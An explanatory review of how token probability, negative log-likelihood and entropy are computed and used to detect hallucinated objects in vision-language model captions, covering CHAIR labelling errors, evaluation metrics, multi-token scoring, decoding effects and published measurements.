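# Token confidence and entropy as signals of hallucinated objects in image captions

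## What counts as a hallucinated object, and how is one identified?

Object hallucination occurs when a machine-written image caption names an object that is not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a woman on the phone, which the captioning program Neural Baby Talk described as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." There is no bench in the photograph. Such errors matter most to people who cannot check the image, such as visually impaired users, some of whom would rather have a correct caption than a complete one.

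Captions now mostly come from vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and write text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The user supplies the photograph and an instruction such as "Describe this image in detail". The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (tens of thousands of entries), takes one token, adds it to the text, and computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, write the probability at step $t$ as

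$$p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the image together with the instruction, $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written so far, $y_t$ is the candidate for the next token, and $\theta$ stands for the model's learned parameters. In their experiments the model always takes the most probable token, so the same image gives the same caption every time.

The probability depends on the text so far as well as on the image, so a model can name a bench that isn't in the photograph. Suppose a caption has reached "while sitting on a". The next word almost has to be something to sit on, whatever the photograph shows. With made-up figures, the model might give "bench" a probability of 0.35 and "chair" 0.25, with the rest spread thinly over other tokens, and it would write "bench". Earlier in the same caption, after "talking on a cell", it might have given "phone" 0.99.

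A hallucinated object is one that the caption says is in the image when it is not, and a real object is one that the caption mentions and the image contains. In the made-up example, the hallucinated object had a probability of 0.35 and the real one 0.99. If captions in general showed this pattern, a simple threshold would find hallucinated objects with almost no extra computation, since the model computes these probabilities anyway. Testing this requires thousands of object words, each with the model's probabilities (or a score computed from them, such as negative log-likelihood or entropy) and a label of real or hallucinated. The probabilities are easy to record, but the labels are harder to obtain, and researchers usually get them from a procedure called CHAIR.

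### How CHAIR labels the objects in a caption

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in "Object Hallucination in Image Captioning". It relies on Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For each image, people outlined the objects that belong to 80 classes, from "person" to "toothbrush", and wrote several captions.

The procedure splits the machine's caption into words, turns plurals into singulars, and looks each word up in a list of synonyms. The list that Rohrbach and colleagues released with their code maps "seat" and "stool" to the class "chair", "desk" to "dining table", and several dozen words, including "skier" and "villager", to "person". A rule for two-word names keeps "hot dog" from counting as "dog". *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out that without the synonyms, a caption that mentions a dog would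 count as wrong when the human caption used "puppy".

That gives the set of classes in the caption. For the image's set, CHAIR combines the classes that annotators outlined with those that the same word matching finds in the human captions. It needs both sources because each has gaps. The annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, although people call both "table", and caption writers leave out much of what they see. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone inflated the measured hallucination rates. An object counts as hallucinated if its class is in the caption's set but not the image's. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) writes this as a set difference, $O_{\text{hall}} = O_{\text{cap}} \setminus O_{\text{img}}$.

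Two rates come out of the labels, one per object and one per caption:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In the bench caption, CHAIR counts a person (from "woman"), a cell phone and a bench. Only the bench is hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 1/3 and CHAIRs is 1/1. Another program's caption for the same photograph, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", has two objects, both real. Pooling the two captions gives a CHAIRi of 1/5, or 20%, and a CHAIRs of 1/2, or 50%.

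The per-caption rate depends heavily on length. The 2018 programs wrote single-sentence captions, and between 7.4% and 17.7% of them contained a hallucinated object. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) measured 58.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model whose captions average 332 words. The per-mention rates (CHAIRi) are similar, at 5.4% to 12.9% for the 2018 programs and 11.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. A low rate can also come from saying very little. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that a program could get a perfect score by answering "A natural scene" to nearly every image. For this reason, *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) recommends reporting recall, the share of the image's objects that the caption covers, alongside CHAIR.

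Studies of detection usually count objects differently from CHAIRi, which counts every mention. Chen and colleagues, for example, score each object once, at its first mention. This gives a higher hallucination rate (the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated) because captions return to real objects more often than to invented ones. The Qwen3.5-9B captions that Wang and Lai collected have a CHAIRi of 11.0%, but counted by first mentions they contain 1,224 real objects and 491 hallucinated ones, a hallucination rate of 28.6%.

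### Where the labels go wrong

CHAIR matches words regardless of their meaning in the sentence, so it counts "orange" in "an orange cat" as the fruit. Chen and colleagues found this error so often, mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, that they excluded the word "orange" from their main analysis (including it did not change their conclusions). The official script also reduces the verb "seated" to "seat", which the synonym list maps to "chair", and it counts "tied" as a necktie. CHAIR can even count a hallucinated dog in a caption that contains the words "no dog".

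In other cases the noun refers to the right kind of thing, but the caption doesn't say it is in the image. Chen and colleagues give the example of a caption that calls an empty park "a great place for people to enjoy a sunny afternoon". CHAIR labels the people as hallucinated. Kaul and colleagues found the same with "customers" and "shoppers" in a caption about how invitingly a shop displayed its fruit. Words printed on a T-shirt can have the same effect.

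All of these cause correct words to be labeled as hallucinations. CHAIR also misses real hallucinations. It doesn't count objects within a class, so if the image contains one person and the caption describes two, it doesn't flag the second. The classes are also coarse. The synonym list puts "goat" under "sheep", so a caption that calls a sheep a goat is not flagged. Objects outside the 80 classes get no label, and they may be a large share of what current models hallucinate. On 500 images from AMBER, another hallucination benchmark with its own word list, Wang and Lai confirmed 312 hallucinated nouns in the captions of Qwen3-VL-8B, 153 of which were missing from AMBER's list.

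Some objects are present in an image but not annotated. Kaul and colleagues cite an image-level recall of about 99% for COCO, meaning that if a class is present, the annotators nearly always outlined at least one instance. In borderline cases, though, it is unclear what counts as present. *HallE-Control* (2023) describes COCO images in which only a person's knees are visible, or in which passengers sit behind a train window and even a human observer struggles to count them. A long caption is more likely than a short one to mention such objects.

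The most detailed audit is Wang and Lai's, which examined the 440 objects that the official script labelled as hallucinated in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions of 500 COCO images. Fixed rules identified 127 of them as plain word-matching errors. Claude Opus 5.5, a vision-language model from Anthropic, then compared the other 313 with the images in two independent passes, without being shown the official labels.

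| What the "hallucinated" object turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| "Orange" as a colour | 80 |
| A verb or other non-noun form, such as "seated" | 44 |
| A negation or other matching error | 3 |
| A word used in another sense, such as "vessel" in "vessel sink", read as a boat | 114 |
| A borderline member of the class | 41 |
| Present in the image but not annotated | 33 |
| Unclear, or the two passes disagreed | 67 |
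| Absent from the image in both passes | 58 |

Both passes found the object absent for only 58 of the 440 labels, about 13%. Requiring both passes to agree makes this a strict count, and the judge was a model that can misread a picture. But counting every object that either pass found absent gives only 99, less than a quarter. A detector that flagged exactly the objects missing from the images would score badly against such labels. The labels can also distort measurements of confidence, since a model may write "orange" with high probability because the cat is orange, and the word is then recorded as a confident hallucination.

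CHAIR's hallucination labels are more accurate for older models. The same fixed rules removed only 9 of 431 labels for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which researchers in this field have used heavily and whose captions are less than a third as long, though Wang and Lai did not repeat the check against the images for this model. Kaul and colleagues had people judge a sample of captions from models of 2023 and 2024, and estimated that 91% of CHAIR's hallucination labels were correct. The labels used for LLaVA-1.5 results are therefore fairly sound, but results on recent models with long captions deserve more suspicion, at least where nobody has filtered out the known errors.

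Several groups have tried to replace word matching. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) widened the vocabulary to any object. It uses a language model to extract the visible objects from the caption and from human reference captions, then adds an object detector's output to the reference objects. The language model also marks hedged objects ("possibly a Frisbee") so that the method can leave them out, and for "fork or knife" one correct object is enough. A second model measures how similar in meaning each caption object is to each reference object, and an algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. An object that is poorly matched in this pairing gets a low score and is probably hallucinated. On captions with deliberately swapped objects, many from outside COCO's classes, ALOHa correctly identified a hallucinated object in 45% of the flawed captions,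 against 14% for CHAIR. When the swapped words all came from COCO's list, CHAIR did much better than ALOHa, 79% to 40%. ALOHa also needs reference captions and depends on a commercial language model that may change. CHAIR takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, which is probably why Chen and colleagues were still using it in 2026.

### How to score a detector

Once every object has a label, researchers can test how well a detector's scores predict the labels. The detector gives each object a score, with higher scores for more suspicious objects. *MetaToken* (2024) codes the labels as 1 for hallucinated and 0 for real. Using the detector requires choosing a threshold and flagging the objects that score above it. Precision is then the share of flagged objects that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated objects that the detector flags. A lower threshold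 raises recall and usually lowers precision, so researchers prefer measures that summarize performance across all thresholds.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector ranks a random hallucinated object above a random real one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) summarises precision over all levels of recall. A common way to compute it is to go down the ranking from the most suspicious object and average the precision at each hallucinated object.

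AUROC and AUPRC can disagree badly when hallucinated objects are rare. Suppose a detector ranks ten objects from most to least likely to be hallucinated, and the two that are hallucinated come second and fourth. It ranks the hallucinated object higher in 13 of the 16 pairs of one hallucinated and one real object, for an AUROC of 81%. Precision is 1/2 at second place and 2/4 at fourth, so AUPRC is 50%. If there were ten times as many real objects, with 10 above the first hallucinated one and 20 above the second, AUROC would still be 81%. But precision would be 1/11 at the first hallucinated object and 2/22 at the second, and AUPRC would drop to 9%. Someone who acted on this detector's warnings would delete ten real objects for every hallucinated one, despite the unchanged AUROC.

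Captions are less imbalanced than that, but hallucinated objects are still the minority. Across the six models in the main experiments of Chen and colleagues, the hallucination rate ranged from 15.1% for Gemma-4-E4B to 26.2% for InstructBLIP-7B. A detector that guesses at random gets an AUPRC equal to this rate, because a random selection of objects contains hallucinated ones in proportion to their share. An AUPRC of 30% is therefore about twice the guessing baseline on Gemma's captions but only slightly above it on InstructBLIP's.

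## How are confidence and entropy computed for an object in a caption?

A detector needs one score per object, but the model produces tens of thousands of probabilities for every token. An object's name may also span several tokens and appear several times in the caption. There is more than one way to reduce these probabilities to a single score, so two studies that both report results for "entropy" may have computed it differently.

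### Scores for a single token

The usual measure of confidence is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote:

$$\text{NLL}(y_t) = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A high negative log-likelihood (NLL) means low confidence. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.99 has an NLL of 0.01, one with probability 0.35 has an NLL of 1.05, and one with probability 0.01 has an NLL of 4.61.

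Entropy measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Entropy is 0 when a single token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000, when every token is equally likely. *GLSim* (Park and Li, 2025) applies both formulas at the position of the object's name. It then flips the signs, because in its setup a high score means the object is probably real.

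NLL depends on which token the model wrote. Entropy does not, because it is the average NLL over all the tokens the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that after "talking on a cell" the model gives "phone" a probability of 0.99 and "tower" 0.01. The entropy at that position is 0.06 whichever word the model writes, but the NLL is 0.01 for "phone" and 4.61 for "tower".

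Confidence and entropy are easy to mix up because some papers use "entropy" as shorthand for a token's cross-entropy, which is the negative log of its probability and the quantity that training minimizes. *Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites the right source for each score in its text, but its main results table swaps their publication years. If a paper prints its formula, that is a safer guide than its label.

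Some studies use three other scores:

- Maximum softmax probability is the probability of the most likely token, $\max_v p(v)$.
- Margin is the gap between the two most likely tokens, $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$. A small margin means that the model had a close second choice.
- Energy is $-\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$, where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the raw number from which the model calculates its probability: $p(v) = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Low energy counts as confident.

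Energy is the only one of the three scores that can't be calculated from the probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares its detector with all three scores and with entropy.

The same word can have equal confidence but different entropy in two captions. In a made-up example, the model writes "couch" with a probability of 0.50 in both. In the first caption, "sofa" has the other 0.50. In the second, fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, so the entropy is higher.

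| Score | One rival ("sofa") | Fifty rivals |
|---|---|---|
| NLL of "couch" | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Margin | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 2.65 |

The second couch is more doubtful by entropy, the first is more doubtful by margin, and NLL is the same for both. In the first caption, though, the model's uncertainty is only between two names for the same piece of furniture. In the second, some of the fifty alternatives may be other objects, while others may be adjectives such as "leather" that would be followed by "couch" anyway. All of these scores measure uncertainty about the next token, which is only a proxy for uncertainty about what is in the picture. A probability of 0.50 also doesn't mean that there is an even chance of a couch. Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, list this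 lack of calibration as a limitation of their own confidence scores. It doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

If the model always writes its most likely token, maximum softmax probability is the probability of the written token, so it ranks single-token objects exactly as NLL does. Entropy is never lower than NLL, because it averages the NLL of all tokens and none is more likely than the written one. When the model is confident, entropy can't be much higher either. With a probability of 0.99 and a vocabulary of 50,000, it is at most about 0.16. The two scores can therefore disagree substantially only about objects where the model was already unsure, and neither flags a hallucinated object written with a probability of 0.99.

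In the appendix to their paper, Petryk and colleagues compared several formulas on captions by OFA, a captioning model that predates the current generation of vision-language models. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, with correct objects as the positive class. About 98.3% of the objects were correct, so guessing would score about 98.3%. The probability of the written token scored 99.07%, entropy 99.00%, the raw logit 98.77% and energy 98.43%. Energy was barely better than guessing. Probability and entropy were close to each other, which fits the mathematics above.

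### Finding the object's tokens

CHAIR labels words, but the model assigns probabilities to tokens, so the two have to be matched. Chen and colleagues found that simply searching the caption for the first appearance of the object's name can produce the wrong match. If "tablecloth" comes before "table", the search may stop at "tablecloth" and return the wrong token's score. Some tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) also drop the spaces when they turn tokens back into text, so neighboring words can run together and form an object's name. For instance, "them an" becomes "theman", which contains "man".

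Chen and colleagues therefore require a space or punctuation mark on both sides of the match, allow for plurals, and check the neighboring words against the original caption. If a match fails, they move on to the next occurrence. They doubt that this changes benchmark results much, and they admit that some false matches remain. *HaloProbe* (2026), a detection method that uses several kinds of signal, instead records the character position where each word starts in the caption and looks up the token at that position.

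The probabilities for "bench" come from the output that the model computes after reading "sitting on a", one position before "bench". Reading the entropy one position too late gives the model's uncertainty about the word after "bench". Similarly, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* that they take their attention weights from the position that predicts the object's token.

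### Objects whose names take several tokens

Fifteen of COCO's 80 class names consist of two words, such as "tennis racket" and "wine glass". Models also split single words into multiple tokens. According to *HaloProbe*, this is common in older models such as LLaVA, Shikra and MiniGPT-4, while Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 use nearly one token per word. In newer models, the names that span several tokens are therefore mostly two-word names.

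Suppose the model writes "tennis" with a probability of 0.30 and then "racket" with 0.98. In another caption it writes "baseball" with 0.95 and then "bat" with 0.40. The common rules give these scores:

| Rule | "tennis racket" (0.30, 0.98) | "baseball bat" (0.95, 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| NLL of the first token | 1.20 | 0.05 |
| NLL of the last token | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Mean NLL | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Summed NLL | 1.22 | 0.97 |
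| Minimum probability | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Using the first token makes sense for "tennis racket" because the model picks the object when it writes "tennis". The word "racket" then follows almost automatically, so its confidence of 0.98 has little to do with the image.

The first-token rule fails for "baseball bat" if the photograph shows a player with a baseball glove and no bat. The model's high confidence in "baseball" is justified, and the mistake comes at "bat", where its confidence was lower. Scored by its first token, the hallucinated bat has an NLL of 0.05 and would rank among the objects in the caption that seem least likely to be hallucinated. The same thing can happen with a "wine glass" that is really a wine bottle, or with "toothbrush" in a model that splits the word after "tooth". The rule can also raise a false alarm. "Tennis" in "tennis racket" might have a probability of only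 0.30 because "racket" on its own had 0.25, even though both would have named the same object.

The other rules have their own problems. Summed NLL has the cleanest meaning, since it is minus the log of the probability of the whole name (0.30 × 0.98 = 0.294). But every extra token adds to it. A word in three pieces with a probability of 0.80 each gets 0.67, which makes it more suspicious than a one-token word with a probability of 0.55, at 0.60. The mean corrects for length and overdoes it, because predictable endings dilute the doubt: if three pieces at 0.98 follow a first piece at 0.30, the mean NLL is only 0.32, about a quarter of the first token's. The minimum probability avoids the dilution and catches the hesitation wherever it occurs, though a longer name still has more chances of containing an unlikely token. (For entropy, the equivalent is to take the maximum.)

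Most of the recent studies (Chen and colleagues, Park and Li, Lai and colleagues, and *HaloProbe*) use the object's first token. Chen and colleagues say they are following earlier work, as do Lai and colleagues. Song and colleagues average the scores over all of the object's tokens. Petryk and colleagues used validation images to choose how to combine the token scores. They chose the minimum for the model's own probabilities and the average for a separate confidence estimator that they had trained.

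Park and Li compared three of these rules (the first token, the last token and the average) using their own score, GLSim, rather than NLL or entropy. GLSim compares the model's internal representations of the object word and of the image. The AUROCs were 83.7%, 83.3% and 83.4% respectively on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 84.8%, 84.0% and 84.2% on the 13B version.

These results probably don't carry over well to output probabilities. Once the model has read "racket", its internal representation of that word also contains information about "tennis", so a score based on representations can work with either token. The probability of "racket" is conditional on "tennis", so it carries almost no information about whether "tennis" was correct. The last token should therefore do much worse for NLL than it did for GLSim. The choice between the first token and the minimum remains open. It may not change the overall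 AUROC much in models that write most objects as one token, but it determines how multi-token objects such as "baseball bat" are scored.

### Objects mentioned more than once

Once a caption mentions a bench, a later mention of "the bench" is easy to predict, whether or not the photograph contains one. If the model gives "bench" a probability of 0.35 the first time and 0.95 the second, the two NLLs are 1.05 and 0.05. Their average is 0.55, so repeating a hallucinated object would lower its average NLL and make it harder to detect.

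Chen and colleagues score only the first mention because they expect hallucinated objects to look most suspicious there. They also argue that a user wants to know whether an object is hallucinated at all, so one warning is enough. Park and Li also score only the first mention. *HaloProbe* counts the repetitions and marks which mention came first, so a trained detector can use repetition as a separate clue. Synonyms complicate the first-mention rule slightly. A caption that says "woman" and later "person" has two first mentions when counted by word, but only one when counted by CHAIR class.

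### What decoding settings do to the scores

Decoding is the procedure for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities, and greedy decoding always chooses the most likely token. Chen and colleagues and Park and Li both use greedy decoding, with a limit of 512 tokens per caption. A high NLL therefore means that even the most likely token had a low probability.

With sampling, the model draws the next token at random according to its probabilities, so it will sometimes write "tower" after "cell" even when it gave "phone" a probability of 0.99 and "tower" only 0.01. The NLL of "tower" is then high, at 4.61, but the entropy is low because the distribution is the same whichever token is drawn. NLL therefore has an advantage under sampling that experiments with greedy decoding can't measure.

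Sampling usually comes with a temperature $T$, which divides the logits before the model converts them to probabilities:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it. The ranking of tokens at any one position stays the same, but the ranking of objects across a caption can change. Suppose "couch" has a probability of 0.50 with "sofa" as its only rival, and at another position "bench" has 0.45 with 55 rivals at 0.01 each. At a temperature of 1, "couch" has the higher probability. At 0.5, "couch" stays at 0.50 but "bench" rises to 0.97. A detector's AUROC can therefore depend on the temperature used to compute the probabilities. As the temperature approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1 (barring ties) and the scores become useless, so experiments with greedy decoding have to use the probabilities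 from before temperature scaling.

Nucleus sampling causes a similar distortion. It keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If "bench" has a probability of 0.35 and "chair" 0.25, a cutoff of 0.60 leaves just these two, and "bench" rises to 0.58. A study that uses sampling should report whether its scores were computed before or after such changes.

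Beam search develops several candidate captions in parallel and normally returns the one whose log probabilities have the highest sum. The winner can contain a token that was not the most likely at its position, provided that the rest of the caption was predictable enough to make up for it. NLL and maximum softmax probability then no longer agree. Petryk and colleagues, who generated 25 candidates per image, point out that a fluent, detailed caption with one hallucinated word can beat a plainer correct one. (They used minimum and average confidence to re-rank the candidates.)

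Decoding also changes which objects appear in the captions. Song and colleagues measured a CHAIRi of 13.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, 14.1% with beam search and 16.4% with nucleus sampling. The length limit had a bigger effect, with greedy captions cut off at 64 tokens having a CHAIRi of only 6.6%. Two studies that use the same model, images and formula can therefore test their detectors on quite different sets of objects.

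### What access the scores require

NLL requires only the probability of each token the model wrote. Margin requires the top two probabilities at each position, entropy requires the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, and energy requires the logits. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can get all of these values. Users of a commercial model get only what the provider's interface returns, which may be the text alone or the text with probabilities for the written tokens and a few alternatives.

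A short list of alternatives is enough to compute NLL and margin but not entropy. Suppose the interface returns only "bench" at 0.35 and "chair" at 0.25. The remaining 0.40 could belong to two other tokens or be spread over the rest of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the true entropy could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 5.4. Rescaling the two known probabilities to sum to 1 gives an entropy of 0.68, which is below the lowest possible true value.

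An open-weight model can also score a caption that it didn't write. In part of their work, Petryk and colleagues feed an image and a finished caption into a captioning model and read off the probability of each token. Wen and colleagues similarly score a given token when they gray out part of the image and measure how far the probability of the object's token falls. Scoring a commercial model's caption this way would yield an NLL and an entropy for every object, but these would measure the scoring model's confidence, which may differ from that of the model that wrote the caption.

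## Are hallucinated objects generated with less confidence than real ones?

Hallucinated objects are, on average, generated with less confidence than real ones. Researchers have found this consistently with both NLL and entropy, in small captioning models from 2021 and in vision-language models up to 2026. But many real objects are also generated with low confidence, and part of the gap comes from grammar rather than from uncertainty about what the photograph shows.

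There is reason to expect models to be less confident in hallucinated objects than in real ones. If a photograph clearly shows a cat, the model should give nearly all of its probability to "cat" when it names the animal. If the photograph shows a blurred shape on a table, the model may spread its probability over "cup", "vase", "bottle" and "candle". Most of these are wrong, so the word it writes is likely to be a hallucination. But a model could also be confident in a hallucinated object. Models learn to predict the words people write, and "knife" follows "a fork and a" so regularly that a model could give it a probability near 1 whether or not the photograph shows a knife.

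### What entropy can and can't reveal

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, made this expectation more precise. At each position in the caption, they divide the vocabulary $V$ into tokens that suit the image and the text so far, and a set $V_h$ of tokens that would be false. If the model samples its next token, the probability of a hallucination at that position is the total probability of the false tokens:

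$$P(\text{hallucination}) = \sum_{v \in V_h} p(v)$$

Entropy is a sum over the vocabulary, so it splits in the same way:

$$H = \underbrace{-\sum_{v \in V \setminus V_h} p(v)\log p(v)}_{\text{suitable part}} \; \underbrace{-\sum_{v \in V_h} p(v)\log p(v)}_{\text{unsuitable part}}$$

The suitable part is large when several continuations are correct, such as "couch" and "sofa". The unsuitable part is large when the model gives considerable probability to false tokens, either because they are easy to confuse with the right ones or because the model needed more training.

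If the hallucination probability is near zero, every false token has a tiny probability $p$, so the unsuitable part is also near zero because $-p \log p$ shrinks to zero along with $p$. But the unsuitable part is also small when the model is almost certain to write a particular false token. A false token with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.05 to the unsuitable part. At 0.37 it adds 0.37, the most any single token can add, and at 0.99 it adds only 0.01. For this reason, Xiao and Wang could not derive a law that more entropy always means more hallucination.

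In practice the two parts can't be computed separately, since that would require knowing which tokens are false. A detector has only their sum. Suppose a photograph shows a couch and no bench, and consider three made-up sets of probabilities:

| Model's probabilities | Hallucination probability | Suitable part | Unsuitable part | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "couch" 0.50, "sofa" 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
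| "couch" 0.50, "bench" 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| "couch" 0.01, "bench" 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Entropy is the same when a model gives equal probability to two correct words as when it gives equal probability to a correct word and a hallucinated one. It is lower still when the model gives nearly all the probability to a hallucinated word. Whether entropy is useful as a warning therefore depends on how often each situation occurs in real captions, which has to be measured.

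### Measurements on small captioning models

Xiao and Wang trained four captioning models on COCO and found that hallucination rates were higher at high entropy in all of them. They labeled the objects using CHAIR's synonym list, sorted them into bins by the entropy at the object's token, and calculated the hallucination rate in each bin. The models differ mainly in how the image reaches the component that writes the text. FC supplies the image once, at the start. Att2In can draw on different parts of the image at each word, and BUTD does the same with detected objects and other salient regions. The fourth is a Transformer, the architecture that most vision-language models now use.

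The Transformer hallucinated more than the other models at high entropy, so the risk of hallucination at a given entropy differs between models. The Transformer still had the lowest overall hallucination rate, which is possible if few of its objects had high entropy.

To find out whether the pattern extends beyond objects, Xiao and Wang took verbs such as "holding" and "eating" from the captions and judged by hand whether they suited the image, labeling 400 for each model. These are the percentages of wrong verbs:

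| Entropy | FC | Att2In | BUTD | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8–1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| 1.6–2.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| 2.4–3.2 | 12.9 | 6.6 | 12.8 | 8.8 |
| 3.2–4.0 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| Over 4.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 25.5 | 43.8 |

Between 0% and 3% of the verbs were wrong in the lowest bin, and between 22% and 44% in the highest. The error rate rose steeply, but most verbs were right even in the highest bin. Some bins must be small, because the 400 verbs were split among six bins. The Transformer's 43.8% could be as few as 7 wrong verbs out of 16.

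Xiao and Wang also show some example captions from BUTD, which they say they cherry-picked. A motorcycle in a parking lot has an entropy of 0.58, and a wedding cake has 0.09. A hallucinated "cake" has an entropy of 5.29 in a caption for a photograph with candles in the background that look like cakes. But a real motorcycle on a dock, hard to recognize because it is covered in vines, has an entropy of 4.80. High entropy in these examples goes with images that are difficult to interpret, and the model sometimes interprets such images correctly.

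### Doubt within a model and disagreement between models

Entropy can be high for two reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data. People call the same piece of furniture a couch or a sofa, so no amount of training would let a model predict with certainty which word comes next. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model. If the training data doesn't determine the answer to a question, another model trained on the same data might answer it differently.

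To tell them apart, Xiao and Wang used an ensemble, which is a set of $M$ separately trained copies of a model. If copy $m$ predicts the distribution $p_m$ for the next token, then

$$u_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad u_{\text{epistemic}} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - u_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual copies' predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is the entropy added by averaging those predictions, which is above zero only if the copies disagree.

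They illustrate this with three copies and three possible tokens. If every copy gives every token a probability of 1/3, each copy has an entropy of 1.10, and so does their average, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If instead each copy gives 0.98 to a different token and 0.01 to each of the other two, each copy is confident, with an entropy of only 0.11. Their average still gives every token 1/3 and has an entropy of 1.10, so the epistemic uncertainty is the difference, 0.99.

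In the captioning experiment, epistemic uncertainty had the stronger correlation with hallucination in all four models:

| Model | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Att2In | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| BUTD | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Transformer | 0.27 | 0.13 |

These correlations are weak, as Xiao and Wang say, but they understate the gap in uncertainty between hallucinated and real objects because hallucination is a rare yes-or-no label. If 8% of objects were hallucinated and their average uncertainty was 1.3 standard deviations above that of real objects, the correlation would be only about 0.33.

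Current studies usually calculate entropy from one model because training several copies of a large vision-language model is expensive. That entropy is a single term in the aleatoric average, which was the less informative of the two quantities for all four captioning models. In the example with three confident copies, someone who had only one of them would see an entropy of 0.11, which would not suggest a hallucination.

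A single model does contain something similar to an ensemble. At each step, many components called attention heads each assign their own weights to regions of the image. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these weights differ between the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the formula for epistemic uncertainty with image regions in place of tokens. For object tokens in captions of COCO images, the entropy of the model's output tended to be higher when the heads' weights differed more. This is some evidence that output entropy reflects how the model processes the image, and isn't just a matter of wording. However, this held for real objects as well as hallucinated ones, so an object can have high entropy even if it is in the image.

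### Does the gap appear in larger models?

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, had the vision-language model MiniGPT-4 describe 200 COCO test images and computed an "uncertainty score" for each object, $-\log p$, which is the same as NLL. Most hallucinated objects had high scores, while real objects were more common at low scores. The analysis covers one model and a small set of images, and the paper shows the result in a chart without a summary statistic. Zhou and colleagues still used the score, together with an object's position in the caption, in LURE, a program that revises captions.

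They also offer a theorem about uncertain objects, but it concerns a different question. It assumes a separate yes-or-no linear classifier for each kind of object, with weights that are an average of its training examples. Classifier $k$ receives a vector of features from a normal distribution, centered on $\mu_k$ if the object is present and on $-\mu_k$ if it is absent, with equal probability. The theorem compares drawing a fixed number of training examples equally from all kinds of object with drawing them only from the kinds whose uncertainty, $-\log \hat p_k$, exceeds a threshold. Here $\hat p_k$ is the average probability that classifier $k$ gives when its object is present. According to the theorem, if the features have many dimensions and $\mu_k$ is comparatively small, drawing only from uncertain kinds gives an average error no higher than drawing equally from all kinds.

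The theorem concerns which training examples to collect. It involves no captions or token sequences, and $\hat p_k$ describes a whole class of objects, so the theorem doesn't show that a particular bench is more likely to be hallucinated when its token has a low probability. Zhou and colleagues also summarize the theorem as favoring "more certain objects", but the rule selects the uncertain ones. In the proof, one step implies that the rule gives more examples to objects that are easy to classify, while the final step requires more for difficult ones. A sign error in the logistic function would explain this conflict. The paper's support for a confidence gap therefore comes from the chart.

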